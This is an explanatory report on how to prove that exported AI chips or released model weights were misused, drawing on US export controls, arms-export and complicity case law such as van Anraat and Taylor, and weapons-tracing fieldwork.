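# Evidence that transferred AI chips and models were misused, and how to make such transfers verifiable

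## What is transferred, who controls it, and what has to be proved

Advanced AI chips are processors that developers use by the thousand to train AI models and then run them. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Companies supply chips and weights to customers around the world. The United States restricts who may receive the most powerful chips because rivals could use the computing power to develop weapons, spy, sabotage networks and spread disinformation, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

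Suppliers seldom see what happens to a chip or model after delivery, which leads to disputes. A government may allege that chips sold to one country ended up in another, or that a released model helped someone carry out an attack. The supplier may answer that it sold to a lawful customer, or that the attacker would have succeeded without the model. To settle such a dispute, an investigator has to prove several things, and good evidence for one may not help prove another.

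A transfer is any export, re-export, resale, release or remote provision that makes a chip or model available to another party. Diversion occurs when an item reaches a place or user, or is put to a use, that its authorisation does not cover. The end user is the party that finally uses the item, and the end use is the purpose it serves.

### Chips and weights

A chip is a physical object with a serial number. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips at issue, sells largely to firms that build them into servers. Those firms sell the servers to cloud companies and data-centre operators, who may resell them. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China through smuggling. He placed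 the leak "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Each sale leaves an invoice, and each border crossing should leave a customs declaration. Smugglers falsify these papers, but they still have to move the chip, which can be in only one place at a time.

A customer can also use chips remotely, usually by renting capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre. The chips stay where the exporter sent them, so an inspector who counts them will find every one. For years BIS, the Commerce Department agency, held that renting out computing power was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the user.

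Model weights are a file that can be copied exactly while the original stays in place, and the copy need not record who made it or when. Weights are transferred in two main ways. The first is publication, in which developers of open-weight models post the file for anyone to download. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, from July 2026, puts downloads of the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, at more than one billion. That figure doesn't identify the users, since anyone who has the file can pass it on. The second is theft, in which an intruder or an employee copies weights that the developer meant to keep private. Because the developer still has its own copy, there is no missing file to alert it.

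Many of the most capable American models are hosted, which means users send requests to the provider's servers and receive answers while the weights stay on those servers. The provider can keep records of accounts and requests and can cut off a customer, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. Export law fits this arrangement awkwardly. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export authorities developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. A hosted model is a service that users can call at any time.

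A customer can also rent chips abroad for a few months, train a model on them, and take the weights home without moving any chips. American officials had this possibility in mind in January 2026, when they attached conditions to sales of one class of chip to China. According to National Law Review, the conditions included a commitment by cloud companies not to transfer weights trained on those chips.

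### Who controls a transfer

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of items with both civil and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. Its main instrument is the licence, which an exporter must obtain before shipping when certain items, destinations, users or purposes are involved. BIS may judge an application case by case or start from a presumption of denial that the applicant has to overcome. For chips, the controls depend in large part on performance, which BIS measures as total processing performance (TPP).

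The rules apply well beyond American territory. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) lists four kinds of item they cover: items of US origin, items leaving from the United States, foreign-made items with more than a minimal share of American content, and foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of American technology or production equipment. The last category lets BIS claim authority over a chip made in Taiwan. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the chip remains under the rules after a foreign manufacturer builds it into its own server. A Malaysian company that sends such a server to China is therefore re-exporting it and needs a licence, just as a seller in California would. A handover between two companies inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer, which can also need a licence. In its November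 2026 rule, BIS also treated a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, even if the hardware does not move.

BIS also keeps lists of restricted parties, including the Entity List. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes this list as naming parties that BIS suspects of unlawful activity or of threatening national security. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled items. A listing is an official judgement based on suspicion, which no court has to confirm. The restrictions have also been easy to avoid, because they did not automatically extend to a listed party's legally separate subsidiaries. In 2025 BIS wrote a rule extending them to foreign companies in which listed parties together own 50% or more, for example through stakes of 30% and 20%, but it has suspended the rule until 10 January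 2027 (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*, 2026).

As of early December 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China, Macau or the other countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5). They also need one to supply a company headquartered in any of those places, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) says this second requirement dates from November 2023 and that BIS confirmed its reach in guidance of 31 May 2026. Since January, BIS has reviewed sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but that none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since halted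 H200 shipments. A rule that took effect on 19 November added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies with American parents, and a worldwide one for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved parties. The same rule formally removed the US controls on closed model weights, which dated from January 2025 and which BIS had never enforced. The Commerce Department can still restrict hosted models by letter. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 12 June the department ordered the AI company Anthropic, in an unpublished letter, to obtain licences before any foreign person could use two of its models, and that it lifted the restriction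 on 30 June. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that three bills with further chip controls were moving towards inclusion in the annual defence act, which Congress has yet to pass.

### The six links in a claim of misuse

A breach of these rules and a misuse of the item are different things. An exporter who ships controlled chips to China without a licence has broken the rules even if the chips spend their lives recommending shoes. Somebody who claims that a transfer led to misuse, and that the supplier bears some responsibility, asserts a good deal more. The full claim has six links:

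1. Diversion or release: the item left authorised hands.
2. Recipient: it reached a particular party, whom the claimant can name.
3. Use: that party used it for a particular purpose, which the claimant can also name.
4. Effect: the use caused harm, or gave the party a capability it had lacked.
5. Counterfactual: the harm or the capability would not have come about without the transfer.
6. Supplier knowledge: the supplier knew of the risk, or could have foreseen it.

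The links from diversion to counterfactual build on one another, since investigators must establish that a recipient had a chip before they can establish what the recipient did with it. Supplier knowledge is somewhat separate. An email in which a salesman refers to the servers' real destination would establish it even if nobody could trace the servers afterward.

An invented shipment illustrates the differences. A distributor in Malaysia buys 125 servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, or 1,000 chips in all. The licence names a data centre near Kuala Lumpur as the end user. The shipment is modest by industry standards but not trivial. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that about 750 H100s supply 12 million TPP, the threshold above which the November rule covers a data centre that rents to Chinese companies. At that rate,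 the 1,000 chips would supply about 16 million TPP.

Nine months after delivery, an inspector visits the data centre and finds 125 server cases with no chips in them. A freight forwarder in Hong Kong hands over an invoice listing 940 of the 1,000 serial numbers, with a delivery note stamped and signed by Company X in Shenzhen. The distributor's bank records show a payment from Company X for a matching sum. The investigators find nothing else. This is about as strong as evidence of diversion gets. It is nearly as strong for Company X being the recipient, but 60 chips are unaccounted for, and the stamp shows only that Company X took in the crates, possibly for someone else.

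Serial numbers and invoices don't show how a chip is used. A chip has the same serial number whether it trains a missile-guidance model or sorts photographs. Suppose the buyer runs a shopping site, rents spare capacity to universities and once sold software to the navy. Any of these activities could explain the purchase. To determine which one does, investigators would need logs of the jobs run on the buyer's machines, a contract, an employee willing to testify, or a technical paper that describes the hardware. The sale to the navy is a reason to look further.

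There is also no evidence of an effect. Even job logs that recorded a navy project would not establish whether the resulting model worked, whether the navy put it into service, or whether it did anything there that older software could not. Proving harm to an identifiable victim would require evidence from the victim's side, such as a recovered weapon, a traced intrusion, or a forged video matched to its source.

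What X could have done without the diverted chips depends on what other chips it owned or could rent. Suppose X already owned 5,000 similar chips, bought lawfully, and that training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. A training run that takes 60 days on all 6,000 chips would take 72 days on the 5,000, so the 1,000 diverted chips saved X twelve days. If X had no other chips and no way to rent any, the same run would take 360 days on the diverted chips and could not have happened without them. The shipment and the evidence of diversion would be the same in both cases, so that evidence alone can't show how much the diverted chips contributed.

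Any question about the supplier has to specify which one. The chip designer sold to a server maker, the server maker sold to the distributor, and the distributor took X's money. The payment is strong evidence against the distributor but no evidence against the other two, who might have noticed that the order was too large for the data centre's power supply, or might have had no reason to check. Regulators can ease the burden of proof by presuming knowledge. Under the November rule, as Holland & Knight explain, an exporter counts as having knowledge of a prohibited use if the foreign data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers. The exporter therefore bears the risk of the data centre's silence, and can be liable even if it knew nothing.

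Public arguments often claim more than such a file shows. A commentator who learns that 1,000 chips reached Shenzhen may write that they strengthened the Chinese military. That assumes the military used the chips, that using them made it stronger, and that it would not have gained the same strength without them. Suppliers make the opposite mistake when they answer a charge of diversion by saying that nobody has shown any harm, because the charge does not depend on harm.

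The real dispute over Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large customer of Nvidia, was at a still earlier stage in December 2026. Huang conceded that chips had been smuggled but said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any to China. He also said that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some shipment inspections were obstructed. The Justice Department was still investigating. On supplier knowledge, The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reports his testimony that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them or would do so. Huang is an interested party, and his testimony covers what Nvidia believed, not what it could have found out. On 23 November the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the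 Entity List, as Lau and colleagues record. The listing adds official suspicion, but Megaspeed's part in the smuggling remains an allegation.

The evidence about model weights has different gaps. When a developer publishes weights for anyone to download, there is no diversion to prove unless the licence forbids the use in question, and the recipient may be one of a million people. But investigators sometimes learn of the use first, because the police seize a laptop with the model on it or a victim keeps the messages it produced. Investigators then have to establish which model the culprit ran, whether having that model made a difference when others were available, and whether its developer could have foreseen the use.

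## When the law holds a supplier answerable for what a buyer did

Legal tests differ in how many of the six links they require. An American prosecutor who charges a smuggler must prove only two, the diversion and the smuggler's knowledge of it, while a family that sues a chip maker over a missile strike must prove nearly all six. Officials apply some tests before a shipment, when the harm is only a risk, and courts apply others years after the harm has happened.

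| Test | Who must show it | What they must show | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | Exporting government, before the transfer | The buyer would use the arms in genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes | Actual knowledge when it authorises the transfer |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | Exporting government, before the transfer | The arms could contribute to serious violations | An "overriding" risk that precautions do not remove |
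| EU arms export criteria | Licensing government, before the transfer | The buyer might use the equipment in serious violations of the laws of war | A "clear" risk |
| US export rules | Exporter before the sale, BIS or a prosecutor after it | The exporter knew of a forbidden destination, user or use | Awareness of a high probability is enough |
| Criminal complicity | Prosecutor | Somebody committed a crime, the supplier's help contributed to it, and the supplier knew | Beyond reasonable doubt |
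| State responsibility | Complaining state | Another state acted unlawfully, with help given in knowledge of the circumstances | Fully conclusive evidence for the gravest charges |
| Negligence | Injured person | The supplier owed a duty, breached it, and so caused the injury | More likely than not |

### Judging the risk before a shipment

The Arms Trade Treaty has been in force since 2014. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Article 6 bars a member state from authorising a transfer if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the arms in the gravest international crimes. Officials seldom know that much about future use, so most decisions fall under Article 7. Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms could help somebody commit a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, consider precautions such as assurances from the buyer, and refuse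 if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty does not define that term. New Zealand declared on joining that it takes it to mean a substantial risk, while Switzerland takes it to mean that the harm is more likely than not.

EU governments apply a lower threshold. They must refuse a licence for military equipment if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer "might" use it in serious violations of humanitarian law. Britain kept nearly the same wording in its own criteria.

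Under US export rules, the exporter makes the first judgement. "Knowledge" in those rules covers certainty and "awareness of a high probability", which BIS can infer when an exporter consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them. The knowledge must concern the destination, the user or the use. In the invented shipment, if the server maker's sales staff saw that the data centre had power for only 300 of the 1,000 chips and chose not to ask about the rest, BIS could infer knowledge even though nobody had mentioned China. The inference would be harder if no one had looked up the data centre, but the November 2026 rule narrows that gap with its presumption of knowledge. BIS can impose civil penalties for many violations without proving knowledge, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully.

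### What judges do with a licence

When opponents of arms sales have asked courts to enforce the risk tests, judges have mostly examined how ministers reached a decision and left the decision itself to them. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, challenged licences for Saudi Arabia, whose coalition was bombing Yemen. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled for the group on one ground. Ministers had never tried to decide whether past coalition strikes had broken humanitarian law, and the court held that they could not rationally assess the future risk without doing so. It did not hold that the strikes were unlawful. The government reviewed the incidents, classed the possible violations as isolated and resumed licensing in July 2020. The group sued again, and the High Court dismissed its claim in June 2023.

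A finding of clear risk did not stop Britain from exporting parts for the F-35 fighter. The British government concluded in September 2024 that Israel might use British equipment in serious violations in Gaza, and suspended about 30 licences. It exempted F-35 parts that went into a pool shared by all the countries flying the aircraft, because it could not cut off Israel without disrupting supply to the others. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption. The High Court rejected the challenge on 30 June 2025 and held that it was for ministers to decide whether to stay in the programme.

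In February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague had gone further. It made its own assessment, found a clear risk, and ordered the Dutch government to stop sending F-35 parts to Israel. On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the appeal judges should not have substituted their assessment for the minister's. It gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence and kept the ban in place in the meantime.

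A similar challenge to a chip licence would have little chance of being heard in a US court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging agency decisions.

### Van Anraat: from a shipment to a gas attack

Few courts have traced the whole chain from a civilian supplier's sale of materials to an atrocity. Dutch courts did so in the case of Frans van Anraat, a businessman who sold Iraq thiodiglycol, a chemical that can be converted into mustard gas in one reaction. He bought more than 1,100 metric tons of it in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 and supplied it through companies in several countries, according to the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), which quotes the Dutch appeal judgment at length.

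Because nobody could match a particular barrel to a particular bomb, the Court of Appeal in The Hague reasoned from Iraq's total supply. It found that van Anraat had delivered at least 38% of the thiodiglycol Iraq received from 1980 to 1988. The judges held that this share made his part "important", even if Britain had also supplied some. But another supplier's chemical could still have gone into any given bomb, so the court also looked at dates. The other suppliers had stopped by the end of 1984. Van Anraat's first shipment arrived towards the summer of 1985, and he delivered about 197 tons that year. The court thought it "very likely" that Iraq had used some of this in munitions within the year. It was more certain about later years, because from 1985 Iraq depended on him completely for new supplies. It convicted him of complicity in the mustard gas attacks of 1987 and 1988.

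A defence lawyer could argue that a bomb dropped in 1987 might have contained none of van Anraat's chemical. If his roughly 1,100 tons were 38% of the total, other suppliers had delivered about 1,800 tons before they stopped, and Iraq might have held some of that back. The court's reasoning concerned the programme as a whole, so it holds whichever batch went into which bomb. Iraq was using hundreds of tons of gas in combat and could continue only because someone was replenishing its stock. The policy of using gas therefore depended on van Anraat "to a decisive extent if not totally".

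*Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* (2008), a journal article, records the appeal court's conclusion that Van Anraat knew Iraq could and would use the weapons made from his materials. His conduct supported that conclusion, as he made twenty shipments over about three years and continued after many, if not all, other suppliers had withdrawn under international pressure. United Nations specialists had publicly reported Iraqi use of mustard gas in March 1984, before his first shipment arrived. The judges also found that he had acted purely for profit. This did not help him, because under Dutch law an accessory must deliberately provide the means for a crime but need not want the crime to happen.

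Complicity in genocide was harder to prove, because a seller who knew about chemical warfare did not necessarily know its further purpose. The trial court acquitted van Anraat of that charge because prosecutors had not proved that he knew Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population, as the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* explains. The appeal court also acquitted him of it, on different grounds.

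JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reports that the Dutch Supreme Court inferred the supplier's intent partly from his continuing as sole supplier after the attack on Halabja, which killed some 5,000 people. This frequently repeated evidence is weaker than it looks. Iraq attacked Halabja in March 1988, and the appeal court dated his last supplies to that spring, so he can have delivered little or nothing afterwards. The years before the attack provide much stronger evidence of his knowledge.

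The appeal court raised Van Anraat's sentence from fifteen years to seventeen, and the Supreme Court took off six months because the proceedings had taken so long. The criminal judges declined to rule on the victims' claims for damages, which they considered too complicated for a criminal trial. A civil court later ordered him to pay sixteen victims 25,000 euros each and rejected a seventeenth claim because it was filed too late, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Dutch businessman Van Anraat sentenced to pay Euro 25.000,00 in damages*, an account by the victims' law firm. An appeal court confirmed the awards in 2015.

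### Taylor: help to an organisation whose method was crime

Van Anraat's chemical had an obvious use in an unlawful weapon, but rifles and ammunition can also be used in lawful fighting. This was the difficulty in the case of Charles Taylor, who armed rebels in neighbouring Sierra Leone while he was president of Liberia. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, set up jointly by that country and the United Nations, convicted him in 2012 and sentenced him to fifty years. Its judges found that he had supplied or arranged arms, including a large shipment in late 1998 that the rebels used in the offensive that reached Freetown, the capital, in January 1999. To find that he knew of the rebels' crimes, the judges relied partly on his daily security briefings, which included press and intelligence reports about them.

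Taylor argued on appeal that help to a war effort is not help to the crimes committed in it. In September 2013 the Appeals Chamber rejected this on the facts. It found that the rebels fought by terrorising civilians, so whatever sustained their operations sustained the crimes. The judges required that the help have a "substantial effect" on the crimes, and that the helper know of this or be aware of a substantial likelihood of it. They did not require him to have aimed his help at the crimes. An appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal had required such "specific direction" seven months earlier, when it acquitted the Yugoslav general Momčilo Perišić, but the tribunal abandoned the requirement in 2014. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter about the helper's state of mind, requiring that an accessory act for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

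A state that supplies another state can also be held responsible. Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for assisting another state's unlawful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if it had committed the act itself. The timing of knowledge can decide these cases too. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had given considerable aid to the Bosnian Serb army, which committed genocide at Srebrenica. The court did not find Serbia complicit, because the evidence did not establish beyond doubt that Serbia was supplying the army while clearly aware that genocide was under way or about to begin.

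### Selling to everyone

Van Anraat and Taylor each supplied a known recipient. Most companies sell to many customers and can be sure that some are criminals. The US Supreme Court has considered the liability of such companies twice in recent years, and both times it ruled unanimously for the companies.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a statute that allows suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it. The US Supreme Court accepted that the companies may have known this in general, but held that liability requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. It found that the plaintiffs had shown no particular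 tie between the services and the Istanbul attack. The less a service has to do with the specific crime, the more deliberate and pervasive the help must be. The Court left open that a supplier could be liable for providing a routine service in an unusual way, or for selling a terrorist group goods so dangerous that the sale itself amounts to aid. It cited a precedent about a drug company that mailed a doctor morphine in quantities far beyond normal practice.

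*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) applied the same reasoning to goods passing through several hands. Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that traffickers carried to its drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most such suits, with an exception for makers that knowingly break gun laws, so Mexico had to show that they had aided illegal sales by dealers. The Court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, because knowing that some buyers will misuse a lawful product is not enough. Mexico identified no particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted. The makers sold to wholesalers, and Mexico did not allege that they had favoured the dealers who broke the law. Mexico also complained that the makers had not made serial numbers harder to file off, but the Court held that this failure did not amount to joining in the crime.

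The facts weigh more heavily against a company that tailors its product to an abusive customer, but victims may still have no way to sue it. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that the networking company Cisco had built a surveillance system for China knowing that the authorities would use it to find and torture them. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed in 2023, according to AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong*. The court held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Cisco provided essential technical assistance and was aware that abuses were substantially likely, which comes close to the Taylor standard. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), decided on 23 June, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without deciding whether Cisco's alleged conduct would meet such a standard. It held that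 courts may not create new claims for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act covers those who subject a person to torture but not those who aid them.

David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026), he stresses that they alleged the software was customised, which separates their case from an ordinary sale. The ruling does not affect criminal law or ordinary injury claims under US state law. Ukrainian plaintiffs are now testing such injury claims in Texas.

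### The Texas suits over chips in Russian weapons

In December 2025, victims of five Russian strikes filed suits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, Intel, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and the distributor Mouser Electronics. They allege that the companies sold parts to third parties that they knew, or should have known, were passing them to Russia. The parts are microchips, processors and programmable devices found in missiles and drones. Mikal Watts, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said he spent nine days in Ukraine collecting evidence. In HPPR's *Texas companies supplied technology used in Russian missile attacks on Ukraine* (2025), he says each drone carries the equivalent of a black box that survives the impact, with makers' names legible on the chips inside. Investigators have built databases of such parts. A maker's name does not show who sold the chip, when, or whose carelessness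 let it reach Russia.

The companies moved the cases to federal court, where Judge Sidney Fitzwater is handling them as a single case. The plaintiffs at first resisted the move but then accepted it. Watts, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said they had learned that the government had told three of the companies that their practices broke export law, but he declined to describe the evidence (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*).

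At a hearing in May 2026, Texas Instruments' lawyer argued that the plaintiffs had to show both that the chips in the weapons that hurt them came from these four companies and that the chips "got there through misconduct". He said the plaintiffs' own evidence, a missile full of parts from many manufacturers, did not point to any one of them. Intel's lawyer argued that federal export law leaves no room for a Texas claim. When the judge asked how anyone would know what ordinary care required of a chip maker, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers answered, "Expert testimony and common sense" (Curriden, 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*). The companies also say that Russia could buy many of the parts legally before the sanctions of 2022, according to RBC-Ukraine's *"Криваві чипи" в ракетах РФ* ("Bloody chips" in Russian missiles). If so, a chip could have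 reached a missile without any failure of screening.

Judge Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July. He ruled that federal law does not displace the claims, which matters for later suits of this kind, but that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in the injuries and that "without it, the harm would not have occurred" (Curriden 2026, *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation Against TI, Tech Firms*). He let them amend their claims, and in August the companies asked him to dismiss the new version too. At a hearing on 6 November, the latest step reported, he seemed hesitant to accept that the companies had a duty to keep their parts out of Russian missiles, and asked what duty exists under Texas law (Brewer 2026, *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes*). The courts have therefore made no finding on whether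 any of the four companies was careless.

In a separate suit, filed in New York, Ukrainian civilians and bereaved families allege that long-range wireless links made by the American company Ubiquiti were a key part of Russia's drone campaign, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine* (August 2026). This allegation is also untested.

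### A seller of AI chips

None of the rulings described here concerned AI chips or model weights, so applying them to AI is an inference. The text of the export rules, however, plainly covers advanced chips.

The Arms Trade Treaty would probably not apply to a chip sale, since it covers conventional weapons such as tanks, warships and missiles, with their ammunition and parts. The EU criterion applies to goods with both civil and military uses only where there are serious grounds to believe that the end user will be armed forces, police or a similar body. In the invented shipment, the named end user was a commercial data centre near Kuala Lumpur, so an official reading the application would have had no reason to apply either test.

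Export law would be the easiest law to enforce against the distributor in that shipment, because the distributor took payment from Company X. A criminal court could convict the distributor of complicity only if X, or somebody X supplied, had committed a crime, and the file contains no evidence of one. Even if investigators later found that X had trained targeting software for an army that was attacking civilians, prosecutors would have to prove that the distributor knew of this or, under the Taylor standard, was aware of a substantial likelihood of it. A payment from a shopping site that once sold software to the navy would not be nearly enough to prove either. The reasoning in Taylor would help prosecutors only if the buyer's operations were criminal as a whole, which might be true of a fraud ring but hardly of a technology company.

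Causation would depend on which court heard the case. The diverted chips made up a sixth of X's computing power, well below the 38% that the Hague court called important, and it is unclear whether that share has a "substantial effect". Under the test in Judge Fitzwater's ruling, the claim would very likely fail, because X would have finished the same model twelve days later without the diverted chips, and any harm after that date would have happened anyway. If X had owned no other chips and had been unable to rent any, its dependence on the distributor would resemble Iraq's on van Anraat.

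For the chip designer, two sales up the chain, *Smith & Wesson* is the closest precedent, and it favours the designer as long as the designer treats all its customers alike. The morphine precedent would count against a designer that kept filling a reseller's orders for far more chips than the reseller's data centres could power, because the designer would be dealing in abnormal quantities with a customer it could name. A specific warning from an investigator would also matter, because it would give the designer knowledge about a particular buyer rather than the market in general.

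### A publisher of open weights

BIS's knowledge test would rarely apply to a developer that posts a model for anyone to download, because US export rules do not cover software published without restrictions on further distribution. A licence that limits how people may use or share the model could complicate that exemption.

An accusation of complicity against a model's publisher would fail because the publisher does not supply the model to a specific recipient. The publisher knows that some of its users are criminals, as Twitter did, but under *Taamneh* that general awareness is not enough. The answer changes if the publisher helps a particular user, for instance by adapting the model for a group it knows to be running frauds. Its conduct would then resemble what the plaintiffs alleged Cisco did, and a criminal court could apply the ordinary rules on accomplices.

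What a supplier learns after its first transfer matters more for chips than for weights. Van Anraat could have stopped at any of his twenty shipments, and each one he sent after Iraq's use of gas was widely known made his knowledge easier to prove. A chip seller is in the same position with every new order. A publisher of model weights makes one decision per release, so what it later learns about the model's users would count against it only if it published another version or gave those users further support.

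The publisher's prior knowledge may therefore matter most. Suppose its own tests had shown that the model gave novices real help in making a pathogen, and it published anyway. A plaintiff could cite *Taamneh*, which left room for liability over exceptionally dangerous goods, though the Court wrote of selling such goods to a terrorist group and a publisher sells to nobody in particular. A negligence claim would fit better, because foreseeable harm is central to negligence and the test results would show what the publisher foresaw. The plaintiff would still have to establish a duty, the point on which the Texas judge pressed the Ukrainians, and show that the attacker could not have done the same with another model. Skipping the tests would be a poor defence in a system that treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as US export law does for exporters.

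The court in *Smith & Wesson* ruled that a gun maker does not aid criminals by leaving serial numbers easy to remove. By the same reasoning, a developer probably does not aid them by releasing weights without a fingerprint that would identify the model later, which is a problem for anyone who wants to trace models.

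## How fieldwork and statistics have linked weapons transfers to harm

The Texas suits initially failed because a maker's name on a chip was not enough to link the maker to an injury. Researchers have tried to link weapons transfers to harm in two ways. Field investigators trace a weapon's sales back to the point where it left lawful hands. Statisticians check whether killings, wars or weapons programmes became more common in the places that received hundreds of transfers. Tracing can prove diversion in a single case, while statistics can estimate what would have happened without the transfers, though only on average and only under conditions that arms sales seldom meet.

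### Tracing a weapon to its last lawful holder

Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) draws on more than three years of fieldwork in Iraq and Syria. The British-based organisation sends investigators to examine weapons that local forces have taken from armed groups. For example, Iraqi police recovered an anti-tank missile's launch tube from Islamic State during the battle for Ramadi, which ended on 9 February 2016, and investigators examined it nine days later. They photographed the tube, recorded where they had seen it, and copied its lot and serial numbers. They prefer to handle items themselves because pictures on social media often leave out the marks and are hard to authenticate.

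The investigators then sent a trace request to Bulgaria, where the missile was made. A trace request is a query to a manufacturer or exporting government about who received an item and when. Bulgaria replied that it had exported the tube to the US Army on 12 December 2015 through an American dealer, Kiesler Police Supply. In a signed certificate, the army had named the United States as the end user and promised not to pass the missile on without Bulgaria's consent. The army was therefore the last documented lawful holder. The missile left authorised possession during the 59 days between the export and the end of the battle.

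The United States had not answered the investigators' own request when they published, so they looked for other missiles from the same lot. A Syrian rebel faction had posted photographs of its fighters with number 365, and the missile from Ramadi was number 286. Since the United States acknowledged supporting Syrian rebels, it very probably sent both missiles to Syria. Nobody has established how the Ramadi missile then reached Islamic State. The group might have captured it or absorbed the rebels who held it, and the investigators could not rule out a direct supply from Jordan or Turkey.

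The investigators documented 1,832 weapons and 40,984 rounds of ammunition. American factories had made only 2% of the weapons, although Islamic State's videos often showed American rifles. The 2% figure may be too low, because fighters prize these rifles and may have kept them before the investigators arrived. Governments sent 67 replies about weapons, and in 42 of them they named the Iraqi government as the original buyer. Islamic State had presumably captured these weapons from it. Another 171 weapons bore an Iraqi arsenal stamp. Together these make up 12% of the sample, which is a minimum, because investigators traced only some of the weapons and many of the rest had no usable marks.

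Captured stock cannot account for the newest weapons. Islamic State seized most of its Iraqi army stock in mid-2014, but nearly 40% of the anti-armour rockets found in Iraq dated from 2014 or later. The organisation concluded that foreign supplies to Syrian factions had given Islamic State far more weapons, and better ones, than it could have captured. It also said the effect of the anti-armour weapons on the group's fighting capacity was hard to quantify.

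Matches between lot numbers need more care than matches between serial numbers, because one lot can contain thousands of identical items. Romania delivered 9,252 rockets to the US Army on 4 December 2014. An Islamic State video shows a crate of these rockets, from one lot, that the group captured from American-backed rebels near the Iraqi border in late June 2016. Iraqi forces recovered rockets from the same lot in Fallujah on 26 June. The captured crate is unlikely to have been their source because the dates are so close. Islamic State had probably obtained other rockets from the lot earlier, by a different route.

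Most trace requests go unanswered. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* reports 1,238 replies to 3,087 requests made between 2015 and 2019. In 30% of attempted traces, nobody could supply the records because the holder had destroyed them, let them expire or no longer existed. The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to keep records for only ten years, and many weapons last much longer. About 2% of the weapons traced were counterfeits, so the named manufacturer has no record of selling them.

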